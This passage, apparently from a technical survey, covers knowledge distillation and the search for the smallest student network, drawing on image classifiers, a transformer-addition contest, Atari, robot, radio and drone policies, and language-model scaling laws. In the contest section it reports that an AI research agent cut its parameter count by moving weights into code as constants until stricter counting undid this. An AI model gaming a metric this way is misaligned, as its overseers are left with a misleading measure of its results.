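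Later studies have refined this finding without overturning it. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students the teacher's architecture and fractions of its dataset, training some on the teacher's outputs and others on the true labels. The more distillation raised a student's agreement with the teacher, the more it raised the student's accuracy. They present this as a revision of the 2021 conclusions, which stressed that agreement and accuracy were only loosely connected. Agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement with the teacher and performance.

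*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used stricter controls. Its students had the teacher's architecture and initial weights. One control group also had these but learned from the true labels alone, in a different order from the teacher. On a dataset of 200 kinds of object, the control networks disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images and the distilled students on 15.1%, so distillation barely increased agreement with the teacher.

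Mason-Williams and colleagues got a very different result with another teacher, which they trained on randomly altered images so that it got only 84% of its training examples right instead of 99.98%. The controls disagreed with this teacher on 19.6% of test images, and the distilled students disagreed with it on 13.6%. A likely explanation is that a teacher that fits its training labels almost perfectly gives outputs that barely differ from those labels, so distillation on the same images is much like ordinary training and gives the student little information specific to that teacher. Most of the extra agreement was on images that the teacher got wrong.

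Distillation also helped students imitate their teachers in particle physics, where classifiers identify the sprays of particles called jets. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared distilled students with the same students trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, cutting the KL divergence between them by more than half on average.

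A search over sizes is more informative when agreement rises with the student's capacity, but in the image experiments it hardly did. Stanton and colleagues found that going from 20 layers to 56 raised test agreement by two or three points, and that going from 56 to 110 improved accuracy but not agreement. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) found agreement flat across four pairs of ResNets, though it tested only two student sizes. If agreement stays at about 85% at every size, every student fails a 90% standard and passes an 80% one, so neither result helps much in finding the minimum size.

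### Why the narrowest sufficient network is hard to train

The difficulty is much older than distillation. Researchers have known since the 1980s that two hidden units are enough to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, but that training succeeds more easily with a larger hidden layer.

In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to the shape of the loss function. Training lowers the loss in small steps, and in a network of limited width it can end in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss even though better weights exist elsewhere. Their citations for this include *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2018).

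Their account of why width helps comes from *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021), which compares the number of perfect solutions with the number of points where the slope is zero but the loss is not. These flat points far outnumber the solutions when the student is as wide as the teacher, but the reverse is true when the student is moderately wider.

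The number of ways a student can reproduce its teacher grows quickly with the student's size. Suppose a teacher has four hidden units, none of them redundant and each with an activation function that has no symmetries. A student with four units must match them one to one, which it can do in 4! = 24 ways. A student with eight units can copy some of the teacher's units more than once, and there are 40,824 ways to assign its units so that every teacher unit is copied at least once. Each assignment gives a family of solutions, because duplicates can divide the original unit's outgoing weight in any proportion.

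Martinelli and colleagues point out that this counting describes the loss landscape but not the path training takes through it. They therefore tested the idea on small artificial teachers whose outputs form checkerboard-like patterns. For a teacher with four inputs and four hidden units, they trained 20 students of the same width, and none reached zero loss.

Another test used equal amounts of computing to train students of two widths. Of 1,024 students with the teacher's width of four units, 2 copied the teacher exactly, compared with 72 of 128 students that were eight times as wide. The narrow students were all large enough to copy the teacher, but someone who stopped after a few hundred runs could easily have concluded that they were too small.

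### Recovering the teacher's width from wider students

A wide student that matches its teacher gives only a loose bound. To get back to the small network inside it, Martinelli and colleagues use the fact that redundant units come in just a few kinds. For tanh networks these are the ones in Sussmann's theorem, such as duplicates and units whose contributions cancel. Every other unit in a perfect student must carry the incoming weights of some unit of the teacher, up to a change of sign. (With some activation functions the scale can also change.)

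Real students are not quite perfect, so the method compares several of them:

1. Train networks of increasing width for a short time, until one gets close to zero loss.
2. Train a group of students at that width, typically 10 to 50, each from different random weights. The loss is the squared error between their raw outputs and the teacher's.
3. Pool the first-layer units of all the students and cluster them by their incoming weights. Keep the clusters that are large compared with the number of students and whose members point in nearly the same direction. Replace each cluster with one unit, taken from the student with the lowest loss.
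4. If there are more hidden layers, fix the recovered layer, train new students for the rest and repeat.
5. Fine-tune the finished network on the teacher's outputs.

Suppose the teacher has two hidden units, with incoming weight and bias (1, 0.5) and (2, −1), and three students have four hidden units each. Of the twelve pooled student units, five might lie close to the first teacher unit and four close to the second, with the other three scattered. Every student has units close to both teacher units because the teacher's function requires them. Nothing determines the positions of the scattered units, so they vary between students. Discarding them leaves two clusters, so the recovered width is two.

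For the teacher with four hidden units, the method returned a four-unit network with zero loss from students of 8, 16 or 32 units. Across 150 artificial teachers, it recovered 118 from students four times as wide. The recovered network had the exact width for 111 of these and at most four extra units for the other 7. Teachers with many hidden units per input were the hardest to recover, and even wide students trained very slowly on them.

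Martinelli and colleagues also copied image classifiers with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 units. They report that the copies were typically less than 10% wider than the originals, but 5 of the 15 copies exceeded that figure. The largest excess was for a ReLU network with 64 units, whose copy had about 123. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 units, the copy matched the original widths except for four extra units in the last layer. The recovered network's loss was about a thousand times lower than that of similar-sized networks trained from random weights.

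The distillation data can differ from the teacher's training data. Martinelli and colleagues recovered a digit classifier's hidden layer using students trained only on pictures of clothing, though the recovered layer had 11% too many units. They doubt that every kind of input would work, and they leave open how many examples the method needs.

The clustering works only if the students reach nearly zero loss, which took up to 25,000 epochs per student for one-layer image classifiers. The authors had only preliminary results for convolutional networks, and their theory doesn't yet cover the shortcut connections in a ResNet. The method also needs the teacher's raw outputs or probabilities, so it suits a deep Q-network but not a policy for which only the chosen action is available.

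Recovering a teacher's width does not in itself improve on the trivial bound. The method becomes useful when the teacher is wider than its function requires. Students cannot detect redundant units from the teacher's outputs, so the recovered width should be close to the rank. The method is still designed to find a perfect copy, and a search that tolerates some error may find a smaller network.

### The smallest transformer that adds

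AdderBoard, a 2026 contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, allows a direct comparison between what a small network can represent and what training finds. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer (the type of network behind language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers. The network must write out the sum one digit at a time and get at least 99% of 10,000 random problems right. One category accepts hand-set weights, while the other requires a general training method that would work on any task.

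There is no teacher network, but each addition problem has only one right answer, so training on correct sums is the same as training on the outputs of a perfect adder.

In the spring of 2026, the smallest entry with hand-set weights had 10 parameters, and the smallest trained entry on the leaderboard had 62. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained one with 57 that solved all 10,010 test problems. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that in October an AI research agent designed an adder with 5 parameters that also solved all of them. This adder proves that 5 parameters suffice under the contest's way of counting, regardless of how its weights were set.

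The trained network is 5.7 times the size of the best hand-set entry from the same spring. Zarechnev calculated a ratio of 1.43 by comparing it with hand-set adders of 36 to 40 parameters, but others have since built smaller ones. The 5.7 ratio doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the hand-set and trained adders have different internal designs. A fairer test would train the 10-parameter design from random weights and measure how often it reaches a working solution.

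Earlier trained entries show that a training problem can easily be mistaken for a capacity limit. Several entrants found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, but better designs and training methods later brought the record for the smallest trained network to less than a tenth of that.

One such improvement changed the choice of training examples. The hardest sums have a carry that runs through many digits, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. For a carry to start in the last column and pass through all nine others, the last digits must add up to at least 10 and each of the other nine pairs must add up to exactly 9. This happens with probability 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or about one in two billion, so random training pairs almost never include such a sum. Zarechnev made long carries common early in training and then phased them out on a fixed schedule. All three runs with the new method succeeded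 at 74 parameters, whereas only about one in ten had succeeded at 75 with the old one. Three runs are few, but at the old success rate all three would succeed only about once in a thousand tries.

Zarechnev also found that a restriction can fail in a larger network and work in a smaller one. Making three normalisation steps share their weights cut accuracy to 61.5% in a 170-parameter design, but networks with 74, 67 and 57 parameters had the same restriction and made no errors. A search that shrinks the student and stops at the first failure can therefore miss smaller students that work.

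The counts depend on what counts as a parameter. Papailiopoulos leaves out fixed position codes, and Zarechnev's 57 excludes ten numbers frozen in advance, eight of them zeros. The rules for a similar contest, in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, include frozen parameters in the count. Ganesan describes how the AI agent once "reached one parameter" by moving four weights into the program code as constants, until stricter counting brought the total back to 5.

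Parameter counts also don't reflect numerical precision. One hand-set adder on the leaderboard has 36 parameters but uses 64-bit numbers, so its weights take up 2,304 bits, the same as 72 parameters at 32 bits each. Counting the bits in both the weights and the program's constants would make the comparison harder to game.

### A protocol for the search

These results suggest a way to search for the smallest student with less risk of mistaking a training failure for a lack of capacity.

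The search should start by distilling the teacher into its own architecture, with the data and training budget planned for the smaller students. If this copy agrees with the teacher on only 80% of the distillation states, 78% agreement from a student half the size does not show that the smaller student is too small. In that case, the training method needs improvement before a comparison between sizes is informative. A second student, distilled from an independently trained teacher on the same task, shows how much agreement with the original teacher to expect without copying it.

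Each size then needs enough restarts. If a fraction p of runs succeeds, k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Martinelli and colleagues measured a success rate of 2 in 1,024 for narrow students. At that rate, ten restarts would all fail 98% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 1,500 restarts. At the wide students' rate of 72 in 128, four runs are enough. Even if each wide run takes eight times as much computing, four take only as much as 32 narrow runs, so widening the student was a far better use of computing than restarting the narrow one.

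After training a wide student to match the teacher, one can remove its redundant units, by clustering or another method, and continue training from the remaining weights. Stanton and colleagues' mixing experiment suggests this could work better than starting afresh, because students that began close enough to a good solution stayed near it. The compressed network then needs its own test against the original teacher.

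Sizes that narrowly fail should be tested separately with longer training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) credits Beyer and colleagues (2022) with showing that students match their teachers more closely after prolonged training on stable targets. Stanton and colleagues object that Beyer's team judged the match by the gap in accuracy, which can close while individual answers still differ. Plotting agreement on the distillation states against training time shows whether a student is still improving. The search should also try a few sizes below the first failure, given the adder results.

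The search can be tested on a teacher for which a sufficient student size is known. Once the search has produced a student with n parameters, that student can serve as a new teacher, and n parameters are certainly enough to reproduce it. If newly initialized networks of size n, trained on its outputs, rarely match it, the search has probably also missed smaller students of the original teacher.

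## Shrinking the student for game-playing and control policies

The 2015 Atari study by Rusu and colleagues was the first to vary the student's size when distilling trained policies. It used ten teachers, one for each game, with 1,693,362 parameters each. Students with 427,874, 113,346 and 61,954 parameters earned on average 108.3%, 101.7% and 83.9% of their teachers' returns, respectively. A student with one-fifteenth of its teacher's parameters was therefore large enough to match the teacher's return on average.

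Each teacher played its game for 500 hours to produce the distillation states, choosing 5% of its actions at random. After every hour of play, the student took 10,000 training steps on the most recent ten hours. Students of all three sizes trained for the same total of 5 million steps.

Many Atari games are nearly deterministic, so a student could score well by memorising a sequence of moves from the usual start. Rusu and colleagues therefore began their tests from positions that professional human players had reached in the first fifth of a game, and they used no human play in the training data.

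### Results by game

The averages hide large differences between games. This table gives each student's return as a percentage of its teacher's:

| Game | 427,874 parameters | 113,346 parameters | 61,954 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 87.1 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| Breakout | 105.6 | 98.1 | 78.6 |
| Enduro | 142.5 | 141.3 | 117.1 |
| Freeway | 103.5 | 103.5 | 103.5 |
| Ms. Pacman | 102.5 | 86.4 | 96.2 |
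| Pong | 100.6 | 103.7 | 96.9 |
| Q\*bert | 129.6 | 130.6 | 107.9 |
| Riverraid | 109.3 | 102.7 | 84.1 |
| Seaquest | 142.7 | 163.5 | 137.4 |
| Space Invaders | 78.6 | 49.4 | 20.9 |

Freeway, where the player only has to cross a road, stays at 103.5% at every student size. Space Invaders falls from 78.6% to 49.4% to 20.9% as the student shrinks. Excluding Space Invaders would raise the smallest student's average from 83.9% to 98%.

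The student-size bound therefore depends on the game. If a student has to equal its teacher's return, the bound is 61,954 parameters for Enduro, Freeway, Q\*bert and Seaquest, 113,346 for Pong and Riverraid, and 427,874 for Breakout and Ms. Pacman. No student equals its teacher on Beamrider or Space Invaders, so the bound for those games is the teacher's own size. If 75% of the teacher's return is enough, the smallest student is sufficient for every game except Space Invaders.

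On Ms. Pacman, the smallest student did better than the middle one. The difference must come from training or from chance in the test games, not from capacity, because the middle network has the same layers as the smallest one plus 64 extra units, and it could represent the same policy by giving those units zero weight.

Rusu and colleagues varied only the widths of the layers. Every network has three convolutional layers, which scan the screen for local patterns, then a fully connected layer, in which each unit takes all of their results as input, then one output per action. In the teacher, the fully connected layer has 512 units with 3,136 inputs each and holds 95% of the parameters. The two smaller students differ only in this layer, which has 128 units in one and 64 in the other. A network that shrank the image further before this layer might need far fewer parameters, just as extra depth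 cut the student for the digit problem from 6,142 parameters to 67.

### Students that outscore their teacher

On Seaquest, the 113,346-parameter student scored 63.5% more than its teacher. Rusu and colleagues take such results as a sign that distillation acts as regularisation, smoothing out quirks left over from training. A deep Q-network's value estimates contain errors, and when two actions have nearly the same value, those errors can decide which one the teacher picks. A small student may fail to reproduce some of these choices and play better as a result.

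As with the Q\*bert student in the first section, such a score shows that a network of the student's size can play well, but not that it can reproduce the teacher's policy. The only sure upper bound on the size needed to reproduce the Seaquest teacher's exact policy is still 1,693,362 parameters.

Scores above 100% also raise the averages. If they were capped at 100%, the three averages would be about 96%, 90% and 79%, and the student one-fifteenth the teacher's size would no longer match the teacher's score.

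Rusu and colleagues also suggest that the teachers are so large because, during deep Q-learning, the network passes through a long series of policies and has to represent each one in turn. The final policy probably needs only part of that capacity.

### Smaller students and other teachers

Space Invaders may not need a large network. In *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and Fazli (2019) trained students with the same three sets of layer widths on seven games. The smallest student, at 3.7% of the teacher's size, reached 94% of its teacher's best score on Space Invaders.

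In this method, the student learns while the teacher is still learning. Both networks train on the same batches of the teacher's play. The student's loss adds the KL divergence from the teacher to the usual deep Q-learning error, which depends on the game's rewards. The student can therefore learn good moves that its teacher doesn't make, so it is less of a copy than the 2015 students were.

The direction of the KL divergence also affected the student's score. The usual direction penalises a student for giving a low probability to any action that the teacher rates highly. The reverse direction lets the student favour one of several such actions and give the others a low probability. On Beamrider, switching to the reverse direction raised the smallest student's average over the last ten evaluations from 16% of the teacher's score to 59%.

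Sun and Fazli also tried two smaller networks on Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders and Breakout. One had 3.2% of the teacher's parameters and the other 1.7%, or roughly 30,000. The 1.7% student's best scores were 96%, 94% and 92% of the teacher's. The larger network has 8 filters in its second convolutional layer and 16 in its third, while the smaller has 16 and then 8, and they are otherwise identical. Having fewer filters in the third layer halves the number of inputs to the fully connected layer, which nearly halves the parameter count.

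These percentages are hard to compare with the 2015 ones. Sun and Fazli had less computing power, stopped training much earlier and call the comparison a rough reference. A teacher whose training stopped early may be weaker and so easier to match. Their teachers' scores also seem to have been unstable. On Q\*bert, the 3.7% student's best score was 76% of the teacher's best, yet it averaged 234% of the teacher's score over the last ten evaluations. The teacher had probably fallen far below its best by then.

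Shrinking the student also lowered its return on Space Invaders less when a different kind of teacher was used. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* covers the same ten games with teachers trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts action probabilities directly. Leaving out the output layers, the teachers have 1,683,456 parameters, the larger student has 422,912 (25%) and the smaller has 106,752 (6%). On Space Invaders the larger student earned 87% of the teacher's return and the smaller one 84%. The 2015 student closest in size to the smaller one earned 49%. The tests used different starting positions, which may account for some of the gap, but a PPO teacher's policy may also be easier to copy.

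Over all ten games, the larger PPO students averaged 94% of the teachers' return and the smaller ones 85%. Networks of the smaller size reached 84% without any teacher. Ten passes over the distillation data were enough for Pong and Freeway, while Breakout and Ms. Pacman took hundreds. The larger students scored higher after a few passes, but the gap often narrowed with more training.

### Who collects the distillation states

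Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, tested three distillation methods at three student sizes. In the first, the teacher plays and the student learns from the states the teacher visits. In the second, the student plays and the teacher labels the states the student reaches. In the third, which is Spigler's own, the student again plays, but it also learns from the game's rewards through PPO, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's action probabilities.

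The students had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, the same number, or three to seven times as many. Spigler trained each combination with five random seeds on 11 Atari games, four simulated robots and four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The Procgen tests used levels that neither the teacher nor the student had trained on. For Atari and Procgen, the average returns as a percentage of the teacher's were:

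| Student | Teacher plays | Student plays | Student plays and learns from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, quarter size (279,300 parameters) | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| Atari, same size (1.1 million) | 100 | 107 | 108 |
| Atari, larger (8.3 million) | 107 | 109 | 110 |
| Procgen, quarter size (142,500) | 72 | 78 | 93 |
| Procgen, same size (626,000) | 84 | 88 | 103 |
| Procgen, larger (4.6 million) | 91 | 96 | 104 |

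Suppose a student passes if it earns at least 90% of its teacher's return. On Atari, the quarter-size student passes when it collects its own states and fails when the teacher collects them. On Procgen, students that learn only from the teacher don't pass until they are seven times the teacher's size. Training must be the reason that students the same size as the teacher fail there.

Such a failure can be large. In the Procgen game Miner, the teacher scored 6.64 on its training levels, while students with the same architecture scored between 2.34 and 4.39, depending on the method. The teacher had trained for 30 million steps and the students for 2 million.

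Spigler's quarter-size students for Atari and Procgen also used a simpler type of convolutional network than the teachers, which may explain part of their deficit. For the simulated robots, all students were plain networks with two hidden layers. The quarter-size student, with 22,700 parameters instead of 95,800, averaged 99% of the return under all three methods. But on the humanoid, the most complex of the four robots, it earned 83% of the return with the teacher's states and 98% with Spigler's method.

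Learning from reward improves a small student's performance but makes the student a worse copy of its teacher. In another experiment, Spigler added random noise to the weights of some Atari teachers, which cut their returns to 34% of the original. Students that learned only from these damaged teachers reached 40% or 46% of the original return. Students that also learned from reward reached 64%, nearly double their teachers' returns, so the size of such a student is weak evidence of how complex the damaged policy is.

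### A walking robot in two layers of 16 units

A walking robot repeats nearly the same movements with every step, so the states collected for distillation vary little. To add variety, Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, added random noise to the teacher's actions as it controlled a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot about a metre tall. The noise kept knocking the robot off its regular cycle. For each state, they recorded the action the teacher would have taken without the noise, so the data included examples of how to recover.

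Xie and colleagues used 600 such examples to copy a policy for stepping on the spot into a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. The network takes 85 numbers as input and sets targets for Cassie's ten motors, so it has about 1,800 parameters. Its return over 400 control steps was 394.24, compared with 394.53 for the teacher. A network with two hidden layers of 8 units got only 92.52, and Xie and colleagues tested no sizes in between.

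The 16-unit student earned just 66.19 when trained on data collected without noise. Its error was less than half the successful student's on its training data, but about four times as high on a separate set of noisy states. The 8-unit student's error was about four times the successful student's even on the training data, so it either lacked the capacity or trained badly.

The successful student's return stayed within about 1% of the teacher's even when Xie and colleagues added noise to its actions, made the robot's pelvis 20% heavier or pushed the robot every three seconds. The student also worked on the real Cassie, which stepped on the spot while supporting its own weight.

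Walking at different speeds required a larger student, and compression reduced performance more. On a treadmill, the real robot reached 1.14 metres per second with a policy trained for speeds of up to 1.2. After Xie and colleagues compressed the policy to two layers of 64 units, the robot reached 0.8.

### A radio controller at three sizes

A mobile phone mast has to choose how densely to encode each packet of data. Denser coding carries more data, but on a poor connection the packet is more likely to fail and need resending. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* describes how engineers at Ericsson distilled a policy that picks one of 28 settings for this coding. The policy has to be small because older masts have little spare memory or computing power.

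The teacher was a deep Q-network with seven layers of 128 units, or about 105,000 parameters. The students had about 15,000, 5,000 and 3,500 parameters. The engineers generated the distillation data by running the teacher in 1,000 simulated radio networks with random layouts, traffic and equipment, which gave about 20 million examples. They tested the students in three scenarios outside the training set: one with a few antennas at each site, one with many, and one with a single user.

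All three students came within 0.6% of the teacher's data throughput in every scenario. Smaller students lost more of the reward, which also counts failed transmissions. In its worst scenario, the largest student lost 0.8%, the middle one 1.2% and the smallest 2.2%. The smallest sufficient student therefore has at most 3,500 parameters if it must keep 99% of the throughput, at most 5,000 if it must keep 98% of the reward, and at most 15,000 if it must keep 99% of the reward.

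The engineers also trained the smallest network by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Its throughput was about 12% lower than the teacher's with few antennas, 10% lower with many and 25% lower with a single user. The distilled student had the same architecture and nearly matched the teacher's throughput, so the network was large enough, but reinforcement learning had failed to find good weights for it.

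Galanti, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Distillation*, report a similar gap between two ways of training a linear dynamical system, a model whose memory changes by a fixed linear rule at each step. Training such a model directly can get stuck at poor solutions. They instead trained a predictor with fixed filters, which has no poor local minima, and then converted it into a linear dynamical system. On one type of artificial data, the converted model's error was 400 times lower than that of a directly trained model, with about 24,600 parameters in each. They also used the method to copy policies for simulated robots, but with little reduction in size. For a two-legged walker, the student had 62,150 parameters and the teacher had 73,484.

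Besides comparing performance, the Ericsson engineers plotted how often each policy used each of the 28 settings. The distilled students' plots closely matched the teacher's, while the directly trained network relied on a few settings and rarely used the densest ones. But the engineers compared only these totals, and two policies can have the same totals while making different choices. For example, one policy might use setting 16 on good connections and setting 10 on poor ones, while another does the opposite. If good and poor connections are equally common, the two policies will have identical totals but never choose the same setting for the same connection.

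In a second experiment, the engineers distilled three specialist teachers into one student. The 3,500-parameter student's throughput was up to 2.8% lower than a specialist's, and its reward was up to 3.7% lower. These gaps are larger than with a single teacher, but the student was combining three policies in the same number of parameters.

### One small network for a thousand drones

The most extreme case of combining teachers is *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025), which trained a separate teacher for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four propellers) and distilled them all into one student with 2,084 parameters. The drones weighed between 20 grams and 5 kilograms, and their maximum thrust was 1.5 to 5 times their weight.

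Each teacher flies only one drone and receives its full state, including motor speeds and any outside force such as wind. The student receives 22 numbers, which give the drone's position, orientation, velocity and rotation, and the student's last four motor commands. The input does not identify the drone.

The student can infer this from how the drone responds. The values in its 16-unit recurrent layer carry over from one step to the next, so they can store information about earlier commands and their effects. Eschmann and colleagues had not trained the student to estimate a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, but they found that a linear formula applied to these 16 values could predict it, explaining 95% of the variation between drones.

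Training took 1,000 rounds. In the first 10, the teachers flew their own drones. After that the student flew every drone, and each drone's teacher supplied the motor commands it would have given in each state. The student's loss was the squared difference between its commands and the teacher's. This resembles DAgger, except that Eschmann and colleagues discarded the data from earlier rounds, partly because keeping it would have taken too much memory. Distillation took 1.9 hours on a laptop, while training each of the 1,000 teachers took 31 minutes on one processor core.

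#### Why the student is not a copy of any teacher

At the start of a flight, the student's memory is all zeros, so it sends the same commands to a heavy, slow drone and a light, agile one that start in the same state. Their teachers would generally send different commands, so the student can't match both. Later, it has more information about the drone, but still no direct reading of the motor speeds or the wind.

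Its 2,084 parameters therefore bound the size of a different policy, one that flies many drones well using only their recent history. A copy of a single teacher might need fewer parameters, because it wouldn't have to identify the drone. It might also need more to match that teacher's commands closely, and Eschmann and colleagues don't report how closely their student's commands match any teacher's.

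One passage in the paper gives each teacher's size as more than three times the student's, and another gives it as about 55 times. The teachers had hidden layers of 64 units, which implies about 6,500 parameters each and fits the lower figure. The thousand teachers together would then have about 6.5 million parameters.

#### The size sweep

Eschmann and colleagues varied the student's size and plotted how long its flights lasted against the computing it needed per step. With hidden layers of h units, the network has 6h² + 34h + 4 parameters, which is 660 for a width of 8, 2,084 for 16 and 7,236 for 32. They chose 16 as a compromise, since a larger student needs more computing at every step. At that width, the policy uses less than 10% of the available computing power even on the most limited of their drones, so a smaller student might still fly acceptably.

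Flight length is also a lenient measure. A simulated flight ends early if the drone strays too far from its target or moves or spins too fast. A student that keeps the drone within those limits but slightly off target scores the same as one that keeps it exactly on target. Eschmann and colleagues chose flight length because returns are hard to compare between drones. Agile drones earn much higher returns than sluggish ones even when both fly as well as they can.

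In tests on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, the student followed a figure-eight path at 5.5 seconds per loop with an average error (root mean square) of 0.19 metres. A policy that the same group had earlier trained specifically for the Crazyflie had an error of 0.17 metres on the same path. The horizontal errors alone were 0.19 and 0.15 metres. The student is slightly less accurate, but it flies other drones without retraining. Across all the real drones tested, its average error on this path was 0.20 metres.

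#### Flights beyond the training range

Eschmann and colleagues tested the student on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The training flights lasted 5 seconds, but the student flew 50-second paths and often continued until the battery ran out. It also controlled a drone with a flexible frame, although all the simulated drones were rigid.

In another test, they replaced one, two or three of a drone's two-blade propellers with three-blade ones. Every drone in training had four identical propellers, yet the student kept the mismatched drone stable and could follow a path. It also recovered after they hit a drone from below with a tool, tilting it by more than 90 degrees.

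Performance got worse on a simulated drone whose thrust was about 12 times its weight, more than double the training maximum of 5. The student kept the drone stable and could follow fast paths, but its height was substantially off. When Eschmann and colleagues limited the drone's thrust to five times its weight, the tracking was excellent. Late velocity readings also caused trouble. Some of the real drones bobbed slowly up and down, and the team reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds.

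These flights show how robust the student is, but its actions couldn't be compared with a teacher's because none of the 1,000 teachers had trained on a drone with mismatched propellers or such high thrust.

### Standards and test states compared

None of the sweeps in this section reports the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action. Xie and colleagues come closest, since they measured the error in the student's actions on 300 held-out states. The Ericsson engineers compared only the overall use of each setting. The Atari studies and Spigler report only returns, and Eschmann and colleagues report how well the drones flew. Irfan and colleagues, whose compressed driving policy appears in the first section, measured both action similarity and driving performance.

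The table gives the smallest student that met the standard beside it.

| Study | Teacher's parameters | Smallest student | Standard | States tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusu and colleagues | 1,693,362 | 113,346 | Average return at least equal to the teacher's | Ten Atari games, from positions reached by human players |
| Sun and Fazli | About 1.7 million | About 30,000 | Best score at least 92% of the teacher's best | Three Atari games |
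| *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* | 1,683,456, without output layers | 106,752, without output layers | 85% of the teacher's return | Ten Atari games |
| Spigler, simulated robots | 95,800 | 22,700 | 99% of the teacher's return | Four simulated robots |
| Spigler, Procgen | 626,000 | 142,500 | 93% of the teacher's return, with reward during training | Four games, on new levels |
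| Xie and colleagues | Probably two layers of 256 units | Two layers of 16 units, about 1,800 | Over 99% of the teacher's return | Stepping on the spot in simulation; also tested with noise, extra weight and pushes |
| *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* | About 105,000 | About 3,500 | 99% of the teacher's throughput | Three simulated scenarios outside the training set |
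| Eschmann and colleagues | About 6,500 for each of 1,000 teachers | 2,084 | Tracking error of 0.19 metres, against 0.17 for a dedicated policy | Figure-eight flights on a real Crazyflie |
| Irfan and colleagues | 73,986 | 6,210 | Passing every driving test | Five simulated courses |

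## Student size and training budget in language models

A language model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible token. Researchers have studied students of language models over wider ranges of size and data than students of game-playing agents, because large models are expensive to run and ordinary text supplies huge numbers of states for distillation without any gameplay.

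In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English text. They judged each model by its loss on new text, the average of −log P(next token). A loss of 2.40 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about e^(−2.40), or 9%. The parameter counts exclude the table that stores a vector for each of the 32,168 tokens, an omission that matters most for the smallest students.

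### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues used different sets of runs to separate the effects of student size, training data and teacher. In one set, they used six teachers and divided fixed compute budgets between student size and training tokens in many ways. In another, they trained students of four sizes on 20 tokens per parameter and varied the teacher's size and training data. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

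The teacher's size and training data turned out to affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to 697 runs. With their estimates filled in, the loss of a student with N parameters, D distillation tokens and a teacher whose loss is L_T is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−2.549) · [1 + (L_T / (1.315 L̃))^11.1]^(−47.0) · (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764.

Here L̃ is the loss that the same network would reach if it trained directly on the same number of tokens, without a teacher:

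L̃ = 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452.

Everything after "L_T +" is the amount by which the student falls short of its teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer, and it grows as the teacher improves.

Suppose the teacher's loss is 2.25, which is what the formula for L̃ gives for a model with 1.82 billion parameters and 36 billion training tokens. The student has to reach 2.40, so its shortfall can be at most 0.15. With 10 billion tokens, a student with 740 million parameters just manages this. Its L̃ is 2.49, and the three factors of the shortfall are 0.127, 0.486 and 2.43, which multiply to 0.150. With 100 billion tokens, a much smaller student has the same shortfall:

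| Distillation tokens | Smallest student with a loss of 2.40 | Share of the teacher's size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 740 million parameters | 41% |
| 100 billion | 286 million | 16% |
| Unlimited | about 175 million | 10% |

With the same teacher and target, ten times as much data therefore cuts the size of the smallest sufficient student by about 60%. The last row comes closest to measuring capacity because its student has unlimited data, but the result still depends on which solutions ordinary training finds.

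The formula's predictions are within about 1% of the measured losses, but a 1% error in the loss would move the predicted size of 286 million parameters to anywhere between about 245 and 340 million. A predicted size becomes an upper bound only once someone trains a student of that size and it reaches the target. The bound must also include its conditions, which here are a loss of 2.40 on this type of text after 100 billion tokens from a teacher with a loss of 2.25.

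The loss function also affects how well the student performs. Busbridge and colleagues distilled a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters into a student with 546 million. The student's loss was 2.42 when trained with the KL divergence from teacher to student, and 2.70 when trained with the reverse direction.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

According to the formula, a student with 198 million parameters and 512 billion distillation tokens reaches a loss of 2.420 with the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and 2.446 with a 7.75-billion-parameter teacher, whose own loss is about 2.00. Training the student directly on the text would give 2.438, so the stronger teacher is worse for it than no teacher. The best teacher for this student has a loss of about 2.22. If the teacher's loss is reduced further, the gap between student and teacher grows by more than the teacher's loss falls,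 so the student's loss rises.

This effect is called the capacity gap. The difference between 2.420 and 2.446 is about as large as the formula's error, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw the effect directly in their experiments. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose with the teacher's size in every case, so the student becomes a worse copy of the teacher as the teacher grows, even while the student's loss on text is still improving.

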